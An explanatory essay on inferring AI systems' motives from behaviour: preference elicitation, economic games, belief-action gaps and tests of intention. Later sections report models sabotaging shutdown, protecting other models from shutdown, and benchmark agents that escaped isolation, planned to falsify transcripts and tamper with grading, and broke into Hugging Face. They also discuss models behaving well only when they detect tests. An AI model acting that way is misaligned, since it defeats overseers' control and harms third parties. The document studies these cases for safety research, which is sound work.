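In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the preferences elicited from language models affect anything else. They offered the models their preferred outcomes as rewards for good work.

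They began by repeating the elicitation with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, on four lists of outcomes. Three lists concerned lives saved, such as those of 1,000 people from a named country or 60 giant pandas, and the fourth contained political policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average and 88.9 per cent in the worst case. Some of those choices must have been easy to predict, because any ranking that puts more lives above fewer will predict many of them correctly. But the rankings also predicted 92.1 per cent of the choices between policies, where no such simple rule was available.

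Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. It did each task twice, from two prompts that described a competition and an outcome that a sponsor would fund if the piece won. The prompts were identical except that one named an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other named one from the bottom third. Three other language models, which were not told what the sponsor would fund, compared the two pieces and chose the better one by majority vote. There were 8,400 such comparisons.

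If the models worked harder for outcomes they preferred, the pieces with the preferred prize should have won clearly more than half of the comparisons that weren't ties. They won 51.2 per cent, which is no better than chance. Other changes to the prompt did affect the work:

| Piece of work | Compared with | Share won by the first piece | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred prize | Less preferred prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
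| Prompt that appeals for effort | Same prompt without the appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful prize | No prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| Preferred prize | Ordinary prompt from the effort test | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

These comparisons rule out several explanations of the null result. Appeals for effort easily improved on the ordinary prompt, so the models weren't already doing their best, and the judges could recognise better work. The preferred prize brought no such improvement. The models weren't ignoring the sentence about the prize, because they did worse work when it named a harmful cause. The gap between the two prizes doesn't seem to have been too small either, since larger gaps made no difference and even a prize of 1,000 human lives got no better work than a competition with no stated prize.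 Allowing the models to reason before writing didn't help, though Zhou and Ackerman tried this only with the essays.

The judges were language models too, and they tended to favour longer reports. Appeals for effort made the reports on technical failures 66 words longer on average, so some of the 76.8 per cent may reflect length rather than quality. This doesn't make the preferred prizes look any more effective, since they added fewer than two words to the same reports.

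The result doesn't rule out a small effect, since the interval includes preferred prizes winning up to 53.6 per cent of comparisons. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the newest and most capable models, because of the cost. They also measured only how well a model did a job that somebody had already given it. A doctor may have a view about which of two patients she would save if she could save only one, and still treat both equally well. Her preference wouldn't affect the quality of her work, but it might still predict what she does when she has to choose.

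Some evidence supports that distinction. According to Zhou and Ackerman, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advising someone where to donate is much closer to the question used to elicit preferences than writing an essay is. The result on advice is also a reason to be cautious about Zhou and Ackerman's suggestion that seemingly misaligned preferences aren't necessarily a safety concern, because a model can do harm by giving biased advice without putting in more effort than usual.

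However, a measurement can fail to predict even a choice that looks closely related to it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites a case where GPT-4o strongly associated men with male-dominated jobs in a word-association test, but didn't systematically favour men when it selected people for those jobs.

### What models value in questionnaires and in games

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested preferences against choices that affect more than one party. Three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, each played three games with a scripted partner. The prompt disclosed the partner's rule. Each game lasted one to five rounds, and in every round both players received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

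- In the *public goods game*, the number is how many tokens a player gives away. Each one returns less than a token to the giver and also pays the partner.
- In the *collective-risk dilemma*, the players contribute tokens to prevent a possible loss. If their joint contribution falls below a threshold, both may lose some of what they kept.
- In the *common-pool resource dilemma*, the number is how much effort a player puts into harvesting a shared stock. Returns fall as the two players harvest more, and the stock can collapse.

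The choices also changed an environmental score, which didn't earn anybody tokens. This allowed Abels and colleagues to describe all three games with one utility function. Leaving out a fixed scale, it is

utility = *m* × [(1 − *a*) × own tokens + *a* × partner's tokens] − *q* × gap between the two + *e* × environmental score

The weights *m*, *q* and *e* measure how much tokens, inequality and the environment matter to the model, and their absolute values add up to 1. The altruism share, *a*, sets how much the partner's tokens count relative to the model's own. At 0 only the model's tokens count, at 0.5 both players' tokens count equally, and at 1 only the partner's count.

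A model that gives little may not care about its partner, but it may also have failed to think ahead. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated five features of the model's decision-making together with its preferences. These were its choice precision, how far it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one step ahead (ω), how strongly it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it picks at random (ε). The probability of an action is

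P(action) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(action when looking ahead) + ω × P(action when looking one step ahead)] + ε / number of actions

Suppose a model would give four tokens with probability 0.8 when it looks further ahead and 0.1 when it looks only one step ahead. If it picks at random from 11 options a tenth of the time, and looks only one step ahead in a quarter of its other choices, it gives four tokens with probability 0.9 × (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1) + 0.1/11, or 0.57. Bayes' rule then gives more weight to the combinations of preferences and errors that make the recorded actions more likely.

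Armstrong and Mindermann's objection applies here too. The priors favour good planning, and Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating preferences and errors jointly doesn't guarantee a unique way to separate them. But they can still test whether the estimates predict what the models do.

They also gave the models 15 questionnaires, ten of them adapted from economics and psychology. For example, they asked the models to divide money with someone else or to spend tokens on retiring carbon emission permits. They used the same utility function to convert the answers into weights.

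The two sets of weights differed. When the prompt didn't say what to value, all three models answered the questionnaires as though their own tokens and the other person's mattered about equally, which is an altruism share of about 0.5, but in every game the share was close to 0. The environment also had much less weight in the games, and almost none in the common-pool game.

That difference is large enough to reverse a forecast. In a public goods game where each token given away costs the giver 0.4 tokens and brings the partner 0.8, the giver's gain in utility, ignoring inequality and the environment, is proportional to 0.8 × *a* − 0.4 × (1 − *a*). This is positive when the altruism share *a* is above 1/3. An observer who relied on the questionnaires would forecast that the model gives away all 10 tokens, while one who had inferred an altruism share of 0 from other games would forecast that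 it gives none.

Abels and colleagues checked this in the last round of each game, when there is nothing left to plan for, so short-sightedness can't explain the result. In every game, the forecast from the questionnaires underestimated every model's own earnings. Muse and Qwen were the clearest cases. In the public goods game, they earned a lot and left their partners with little, while the forecast was for a more even split.

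The partners often did well in the other two games, which could reflect either generosity or selfishness. In the collective-risk dilemma, a selfish player may contribute enough to protect its own tokens, and this protects its partner's too. Only some of the games' scenarios separate the two motives, as the two-part tariff separated the energy-saver from the bill-saver.

The researchers then told the models what to value, using 24 descriptions, or *personas*, such as one that cares only about the environment. Of these, 23 had definite target weights. The inferred weights matched the targets quite well overall, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the questionnaires, but they reflected small differences between targets poorly. In the games, the inferred weight averaged 0.47 for personas meant to give tokens a weight of 1/3, and 0.48 for those meant to give them 1/2.

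The same persona could also produce different weights in different settings. When told to care only about the environment, the models gave it a weight of 0.95 in the questionnaires, 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. Part of that drop may be a measurement problem, because restraint in the common-pool game can also raise a player's own earnings. Still, an observer who had seen only the questionnaire results would not have expected the drop.

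Abels and colleagues used the preferences and errors fitted in one game, unadjusted, to forecast choices in another. They compared these forecasts with those of an observer who knows the persona's target weights and assumes that the model almost always makes the best choice for them. The transferred forecasts generally picked the right action at least as often as the observer's. They did so more often in every transfer to the collective-risk dilemma, but slightly less often for Qwen in transfers to the common-pool game and for Muse in the transfer from that game to the public goods game. Forecasts based on the collective-risk dilemma were the best for all three models, perhaps because that game shares features with both of the others.

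The comparison gives the transferred forecasts one advantage, because they account for a model's typical mistakes while the rival observer assumes that it makes hardly any. Some of their success may therefore come from habits that carry over between games, which would improve forecasts without showing a stable preference. Two other results suggest that preferences carry over as well. The weights inferred in one game correlated with those in another about as well as the persona's targets did, and usually better than the questionnaires did. Within a game, letting the weights differ from the targets improved forecasts of new scenarios even after the researchers had refitted the errors.

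The games were short, the partners followed disclosed scripts, and each game and persona had only one wording. Nobody yet knows whether the transfer would hold with an unpredictable partner or a differently worded prompt.

### When beliefs and actions come apart

An observer who has correctly inferred a model's preferences can still mispredict its behaviour if the model doesn't act on what it knows. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for such a gap between knowledge and action in GPT-OSS-20B, the model whose internal maps Arghal and colleagues had decoded. The model had to navigate a 9-by-9 grid, fetch a key and pass through a locked door to reach a goal. The researchers recorded 200 attempts, totalling 3,194 steps.

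They measured three things separately. Probes decoded what the model believed about its position, the key and the door. Inverse reinforcement learning assigned a value to each situation, chosen to make the recorded steps likely. The third was the step itself. From these they calculated the *belief–action gap*:

gap = expected value of the best step, given the decoded belief − expected value of the step taken

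Suppose the probes suggest that the model is 80 per cent sure it is on one square and 20 per cent sure it is on another. Moving up is worth 2 from the first square and 0 from the second, so its expected value is 1.6. Moving left is worth 0.5 from either. If the model moves left, the gap is 1.1. A mistaken belief doesn't add to the gap as long as the model takes the best step given that belief.

The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to answer at once, and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Better information about its position doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because in situations the probes hadn't been trained on, they identified the model's exact square 35 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13 per cent afterwards.

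These figures depend on the inferred values, which predicted behaviour poorly. The values predicted 29 per cent of new actions before reasoning and 45 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions. Values that predict actions better also tend to show a smaller gap, so some of the improvement may come from the measurement. The method recovered much more from the steps of a perfect planner, so its limits don't fully explain the low accuracy. The 45 per cent may be the more useful figure for a forecaster, because it means inferred values missed more than half of the model's actions even in a tiny world with fixed rules and one obvious goal.

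Okcu and colleagues describe three strange mistakes in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it.

They also interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced a choice, to see how the decision developed. The preferred step changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. Changes in the accuracy of the model's beliefs rarely explained these switches. Only 14 of the 682 switches came with a change in whether any of the model's reports about its present situation were correct.

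The text of the reasoning had far more influence. When the researchers gave the model part of its reasoning from a different decision, it assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the step from that decision, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the step that suited its actual situation. They also inserted one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. This changed the forced choice in every case where the model had given its eventual step a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases where that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed it in under 10 per cent of cases.

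### Hidden goals, prompted goals or inconsistent errors

The mismatch between language models' elicited preferences and their behaviour has at least three possible explanations. The models may have stable goals that questionnaires measure badly. They may take most of their goals from the prompt. Or their mistakes on long tasks may be too inconsistent for any goal to explain.

If a model has stable goals, some of its choices should stay the same when irrelevant details change. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested this by asking twelve models to choose between investment portfolios. Each prompt gave the portfolios' expected returns and standard deviations, which measure how much the returns vary. The model had to answer with one letter and no reasoning.

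The models were sensible about the substance. None failed the tests in which one portfolio had both a better return and a lower risk, and their preferences rarely went round in circles. All twelve disliked risk, which Buchanan and Foster describe with

utility = return − *r* × (return² + standard deviation²)

The risk weight, *r*, ranged from 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. A safe portfolio with a return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 scores 5 − 125 × *r*. A risky one with a return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 30 scores 12 − 1,044 × *r*, so it scores higher than the safe one when *r* is below about 0.0076. An observer can therefore predict that Qwen will choose the risky portfolio and Ministral the safe one.

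The models did much worse when the only difference was presentation. When offered two portfolios that were identical except for their labels, nine of the twelve models nearly always picked the same label. They scored below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means picking each label equally often, as an indifferent chooser would. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse also changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two. Scores on this test ranged from 0.12 to 0.92, where 1 means no change.

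Buchanan and Foster argue that a model's ranking of options is fairly stable and only the strength of its preferences varies, so the order in which options are presented matters only when the model values them almost equally. This supports the idea of stable goals but limits how precisely anyone can forecast from them. The standard remedy, which Mazeika and colleagues also used, is to present the options in both orders and average the results. This measures the preference more cleanly, but a model at work usually sees its options in one order, which may decide a close case.

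The games also support the idea that the models have stable goals, since all three had an altruism share near 0 in each game without being told to be selfish. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides further support. It tracked smaller models through training and inferred how much each one valued being informative, being kind and appearing to be both. These values shifted most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to affect them more than the feedback data or the training method did. The models therefore had different tendencies from training before anyone prompted them.

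But the same experiment shows that a prompt can easily change those tendencies. The models had to choose what someone would say about, for example, a friend's cake that deserved one star out of five. People who want to be both honest and kind tend to say something indirect, such as "It wasn't amazing." Murthy and colleagues told models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative, to make the friend feel good, or to do both. The inferred weights moved in the expected direction, and moved further than for people given the same instructions.

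Other parts of a prompt besides instructions can also change a model's choices. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that models were on average more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt hinted at pleasure than when it hinted at practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal purchase more than tripled the rate. Paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account raised it by 36 per cent. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites other work in which personas and examples in the prompt substantially changed the preferences models expressed.

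The influence of prompts may also explain why the questionnaires and games disagreed. A question about sharing money with a stranger resembles the many texts in which sharing is the decent answer, while a game scored in tokens suggests that the aim is to collect them. If so, the altruism shares of 0.5 and 0 are each correct for their own prompt, and there is no underlying share that the questionnaires failed to measure. Abels and colleagues used only one wording for each game, so their results fit this explanation about as well as they fit a stable goal. Rewriting the public goods game as a story about neighbours sharing a well, with the same payoffs, would help to decide between the two explanations.

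If prompts supply most of the goals, an observer can still forecast behaviour, because she can usually read the prompt. She should infer a goal for a particular model with a particular prompt, and infer it again when the prompt changes. The correlations of around 0.9 between personas and behaviour suggest that this would work for broad priorities. It would work less well for the exact weight given to each priority, or when the prompt doesn't cover the relevant trade-off. Long tasks are harder to forecast because the model's earlier output also becomes part of its input. Okcu and colleagues' inserted sentences show that a stray remark in the model's own reasoning could redirect it.

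Neither kind of goal would help much if a model's mistakes have no consistent direction. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates the two kinds of mistake with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the rooms should be at 22 °C. One controller always holds them at 24 °C, so its bias is 2, its variance is 0 and its mean squared error is 4. Another holds them at 20 °C on a random half of days and 24 °C on the rest. Its average is right, so its bias is 0, but its variance and mean squared error are both 4. An observer can predict the first controller's behaviour by assuming that it aims for 24 °C, but she can't predict the second's better than a coin toss would. Errors from bias look like the pursuit of a wrong goal, while errors from variance look more like industrial accidents. The paper calls the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the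 first controller and 1 for the second.

The paper takes its name from the theory that more intelligent systems behave less coherently and are harder to describe with a single goal. In its synthetic environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew. This can be true even though Mazeika and colleagues found larger models more consistent, because the two papers measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues counted inconsistent answers to short questions about preferences, while error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. For example, if squared bias is 4 in a small model and 0.5 in a larger one, and variance is 4 and 2, total error falls from 8 to 2.5. Incoherence still rises from 50 to 80 per cent, so a goal explains a smaller share of the larger model's errors.

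Some variance is predictable. If a model always picks the first option, its choices will look random to someone who shuffles the options and doesn't record the order. If she records it, she can forecast every choice, though from a habit rather than a goal. Abels and colleagues' forecasts improved when they included typical mistakes, which suggests that at least some of what looks like noise has a pattern.

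The observer in the office building could test all three explanations on her language model. Plan A uses 20 kWh more than plan C, so a model with weight *w* should switch from C to A once drifting would add more than 20/*w* degree-hours, which is 4 if *w* is 5 and 10 if *w* is 2. She can vary the degree-hours that drifting would add from day to day and see where the model switches. If the switch stays near 4 when she rewords the prompt, reorders the plans or puts the model in charge of the real plant, the model has a stable weight of about 5. If the switch moves to 10 when the prompt calls the model a green building manager, the weight depends on the prompt. If the model picks A on some runs and C on others when drifting would add 30 degree-hours, with the wording and order unchanged, she can't predict its next choice from any plausible weight.

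## Finding the motive behind a surprising action

The building's controller has always cooled by day, which takes 35 kWh. One Monday it cools at night instead, which takes 45 kWh. Three things had changed over the weekend. The electricity company started charging $0.30 per kWh by day and $0.10 by night, the meter began to count only half of the energy used at night, and the weather service wrongly forecast an afternoon so hot that cooling by day would take 50 kWh. The controller could be trying to save energy and have been misled by the forecast, or it could be trying to lower the bill or the meter reading. Any of these three motives would have led it to cool at night.

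An observer can find out which it is in four steps:

1. She writes down the rival motives, including any in which the controller has the goal she expected and a false belief.
2. She works out what each motive predicts if one circumstance changes.
3. She changes that circumstance and leaves the others alone.
4. She compares the result with the predictions and drops the motives that failed.

| What she changes | Energy-saver | Bill-saver | Meter-minimiser |
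|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Night (45 kWh against 50) | Night ($2.25 against $15.00) | Night (22.5 against 50) |
| Corrects the forecast | Day (35 kWh against 45) | Night ($2.25 against $10.50) | Night (22.5 against 35) |
| Corrects the forecast and brings back the flat price of $0.20 | Day (35 kWh against 45) | Night ($4.50 against $7.00) | Night (22.5 against 35) |
| Corrects the forecast and repairs the meter | Day (35 kWh against 45) | Night ($4.50 against $10.50) | Day (35 against 45) |

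She should correct the forecast first. If the controller goes back to cooling by day, it was saving energy. If it doesn't, she should repair the meter. Bringing back the flat price would not help her identify the motive, because the faulty meter makes night cooling cheaper at any flat price. Repairing the meter first would not help either, because all three controllers would go on cooling at night while the forecast was wrong. If the controller sometimes picks the worse option, she will need to observe it for several nights after each change and weigh the results using Bayes' rule.

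### What it means to act for a reason

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a precise form of the test in step 3. By its definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent if the same outcome were guaranteed under it. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, not watering them would be just as good for her, so she intended them to grow.

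Suppose the meter works, the new tariff applies and the controller is a bill-saver. It cools at night for $4.50, because cooling by day would cost $10.50. If the owner fixes the bill at $4.50 whatever the controller does, cooling by day becomes just as good, so the controller intended the low bill. The night fans also wake the neighbours. If a building site were going to wake them anyway, cooling by day would still cost $10.50 and the controller would still cool at night. Waking the neighbours is therefore a side effect, even if the controller's world model predicts it. The condition is

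expected utility of the action taken ≤ expected utility of the alternative, with the outcome guaranteed

It holds for the bill (−4.50 ≤ −4.50) and fails for the noise (−4.50 ≤ −10.50).

Anything an agent does as a means to an end also counts as intended. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that has to fetch coffee. It must get the beans, work the machine and stop anyone from switching it off before the coffee is ready. It intends each of these steps, because it would skip any step whose result was going to happen anyway. A robot can therefore intend to stay switched on without valuing that for its own sake.

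When an action has several motives, testing one outcome at a time can miss them all. Suppose Alice gives $10 to charity, and that helping people, looking generous and getting a tax deduction are each worth $6 to her. She gains $8 overall. If she were guaranteed one of these benefits without giving, keeping her money would be worth $6, which is less than $8, so she would still give. If she were guaranteed two, keeping it would be worth $12, so she would stop. The full definition therefore uses a smallest possible set of outcomes that would change the decision if they were all guaranteed. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a set, but the charity's newsletter, which she also receives, doesn't.

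Intention also depends on what the agent believes. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he gets nervous, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him that way.

An observer can't see an AI system's beliefs, so Ward and colleagues add a version of the definition that needs only behaviour. The observer fixes the outcome in the real environment and sees whether the system's policy changes. They prove that this gives the same answer as the original definition if the system always adopts the best policy for the changed environment and keeps its old policy only when that is strictly better. The last condition can easily fail. Once the bill is fixed, the controller's two options tie, and a controller that breaks ties by keeping its old policy will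 still cool at night. The observer would then wrongly conclude that lowering the bill was not its goal. She can avoid this by setting the fixed bill one cent lower for cooling by day.

### Trying the test on trained systems

Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural test to the CoinRun agents by placing the coin directly in front of them. The agent trained only on coins at the right-hand end still ran to that end, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. The agent trained with coins in many places no longer headed for the end, so by the test it had intended to get the coin. The result for the first agent is slightly weaker than it looks, because nobody checked every combination of outcomes that might have included the coin.

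The test was also tried on GPT-4, using a sentence in the prompt to guarantee the outcome it might be seeking. When a user said he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised him to chew the aspirin. This is evidence that the first answer was meant to get him to seek help.

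In another test, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple. When GPT-4 was also told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it worked towards "monkey" first and then "banana".

In one case, a user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text that explained how to make an explosive, and it did. When the user named the explosive and added that he already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him, since it refused once he didn't need teaching. Ward and colleagues offer two better explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive, much as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. Or it may have known all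 along, but the explicit mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful.

The added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and named the explosive, so either could have caused the refusal. As a control, the tester could name the explosive without saying that the user already knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refuses, the guarantee isn't needed to explain the refusal. Any test that changes a prompt needs a control like this, because an added sentence rarely changes only one thing. These were also single demonstrations on an old model, and it is debatable whether GPT-4 adapts reliably enough for the theorem to apply.

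### Resisting shutdown

In 2025, the AI safety group Palisade Research reported that some language models had sabotaged an attempt to shut them down. The models were working through maths problems when they received a message that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. They might have wanted to survive. But they had also been instructed to finish the problems, and they might have thought that this mattered more than allowing the shutdown.

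Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, tested these explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They rebuilt the experiment, changed the instructions one step at a time and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem straight away, so a run in which it looked around before complying counted as resistance.

| What the instructions said | If it wants to survive | If it wants to finish the task | Runs that complied |
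|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how to treat a shutdown | Resists | Resists | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | Resists | May resist | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown matters more than the problems | Resists | Complies | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | Resists harder | Complies | 100% |
| The original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the last answer | Resists | Complies | 100% |

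OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true rate of resistance for that wording is probably below 0.3 per cent.

Gemini's written reasoning supported the same conclusion. When it had been warned and still didn't comply, it wrote that it had to finish its task or at least save its progress. But its reasoning also revealed a motive outside the original pair. Gemini wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in a third of the non-compliant runs under the original instructions, and in 89 per cent of the smaller number of non-compliant runs after a warning. A model that thinks it is solving a puzzle has no reason to fear being wiped, so the fourth version of the test is weaker evidence against a wish to survive than it seems.

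The experiment makes a strong drive to survive very unlikely in this setting, but it doesn't rule out a mild preference that clear instructions override, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge.

Palisade's own attempts at clearer prompts reduced the resistance without ending it. The firmest prompt in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* told models that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's prompts in their set-up and found that they worked less well than their own. A later Palisade paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all sometimes subverted the shutdown. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing rules,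 than when it was in the user's message. It is hard to see why a wish to survive would depend on where the instruction appears. One of Palisade's researchers has since agreed that much of the resistance comes from something like a drive to complete tasks.

Some people still worry about a model that avoids shutdown because it couldn't otherwise finish its work, since this is the reasoning Bostrom expected and it applies to almost any long task. An instruction can forbid one unwanted means to an end, but the model may find others that nobody thought to forbid. Nanda replies that if a model takes its goal from the prompt, people can put limits there too, and he expects better models to understand those limits better. A goal that a model carried from one context to the next would be much harder to control. The two sides largely agree about what happened, but they disagree about how reliably models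 will follow written limits as they plan further ahead.

The two motives also lead to different forecasts. A model that wants to survive may resist being switched off at any time. A model that only wants to finish its task may resist in the middle of one but will be easy to switch off between tasks, so its operator should worry most about long unfinished jobs with vague instructions.

Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggest that the models may be copying the way people protect one another, have a general aversion to harming other agents, or feel something like solidarity with other AIs. The behaviour became more common when models knew that other models were present, but all three explanations predict that. The finding still needs a test that helps distinguish them. One option is to replace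 the threatened model with a person whose work is about to be deleted, because solidarity with other AIs would give a model no reason to step in.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Nobody could rerun the next case with the circumstances changed. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The agent proves its success by submitting a *flag*, a piece of data hidden in the software. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

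METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gave the more obvious explanation, based on OpenAI's first account, that the agents were trying to steal solutions.

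Getting the answers can't have been a sufficient reason for the break-in, because the agents already had them. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and one agent confirmed that the method worked. They broke in more than a day later. This is close to the test that Ward and colleagues propose, of whether an agent would still act if the outcome were assured anyway.

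The agents were not confident that the answers would count. They had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't found the flag through the intended weakness. Many also had tasks that couldn't be done that way. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this is true of 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs. In the days before the attack, most activity on the board concerned ways to deceive the scorer, such as falsifying transcripts or tampering with the grading. Some agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the others after they themselves had submitted their work and stopped running.

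The belief was false, because OpenAI's version didn't check how flags were obtained, and the agents could have passed by submitting the ones they had. But the belief had some basis. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a discussion thread about the findings, points out that the benchmark's public code does penalise flags obtained by other routes.

The scorer explains the campaign's purpose, but perhaps not why each agent joined. According to METR, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. One OpenAI researcher said that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations. Some agents took risks for the group that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. This is weaker evidence of altruism than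 it seems, because several of them believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway and thought they had little to lose.

An experimenter who had the model could separate these motives. She would start with agents that can already produce the flags, as these could, and change what they know and whom they can talk to:

| Main motive | They don't know how scoring works (what happened) | They know that any correct flag passes | They know this, and no other agent asks for help |
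|---|---|---|---|
| Get the answers | No attack | No attack | No attack |
| Learn how scoring works | Attack | No attack | No attack |
| Help other agents | Attack | Attack if others ask | No attack |
| Gain access for its own sake | Attack | Attack | Attack |

The motives would also lead to different behaviour after the break-in. Agents looking for the scorer should lose interest in Hugging Face once they find nothing about it there, while agents that want access for its own sake should keep extending it. One important coordinator did seem to lose interest when others found no link to the systems that ran the tests, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, mostly because a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, so nobody saw what they would have done next. METR couldn't establish why they stopped.

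OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says an internal research prototype, never intended for release, primarily drove the incident. That model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved, and OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away before the investigators arrived, so they couldn't test what it would do if told the truth about the scorer. The agreed scope also prevented them from asking whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

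There was so much material that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that made up the other 5 per cent of the agents. It tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and METR can't rule out that it misled them deliberately. An overly charitable reader might well prefer the explanation "they wanted to understand the scorer" to a less favourable one. The judgements about why individual agents joined depend on the reader's sympathy, whereas the fact that the agents could already produce the flags mostly doesn't. Critics in the discussion thread also object that OpenAI could redact the published text, although METR says that, except where noted, no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions.

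### Good conduct under test

Suppose that an observer has no surprising action to explain. She suspects that a model might have a hidden goal, gives it a series of tests, and it behaves well in all of them. She starts with a probability of 0.10 that the goal exists. A model without the goal behaves well in 99 per cent of tests, and a model with it in 95 per cent. After twenty independent good results, the probability is

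0.10 × 0.95²⁰ / (0.10 × 0.95²⁰ + 0.90 × 0.99²⁰) = 0.046

She would need 59 good results to lower the probability from 0.10 to below 0.01. A single bad result would be much more informative, since it would raise the probability to 0.36.

If both kinds of model behave well in 99 per cent of tests, the probability stays at 0.10 whether there are twenty good results or a million. This can happen because some models behave differently when they detect signs that they are being tested.

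Usually she won't know which case she is in. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that a model with the hidden goal would behave in tests exactly like a model without it. Twenty good results then lower the probability that the model has the goal only to 0.074, and no number of them can lower it below 0.053. She needs a different kind of test to lower it further.

The calculation also assumes that the results are independent. If the twenty tests are the same scenario with the names changed, and the model reacts the same way to all of them, they count as a single test and the probability falls only to 0.096. Twenty tests that differ in what they tempt the model to do provide much more evidence.

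### Evidence from outside the test

Training history can change the estimated probability of a hidden goal when tests can't. If an observer learned that similar training had produced the hidden goal in one model in fifty, she could start from 0.02 instead of 0.10, and uninformative tests would not change that figure. When METR assessed AI companies' agents for its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), it considered what their training had rewarded, the results of the companies' own attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and cases where it would have expected evidence of trouble and found none. It gave little weight to benchmarks that measure a model's tendencies. But training history rarely identifies a model's goal on its own, because a single training process can reward several goals equally, as it did in CoinRun.

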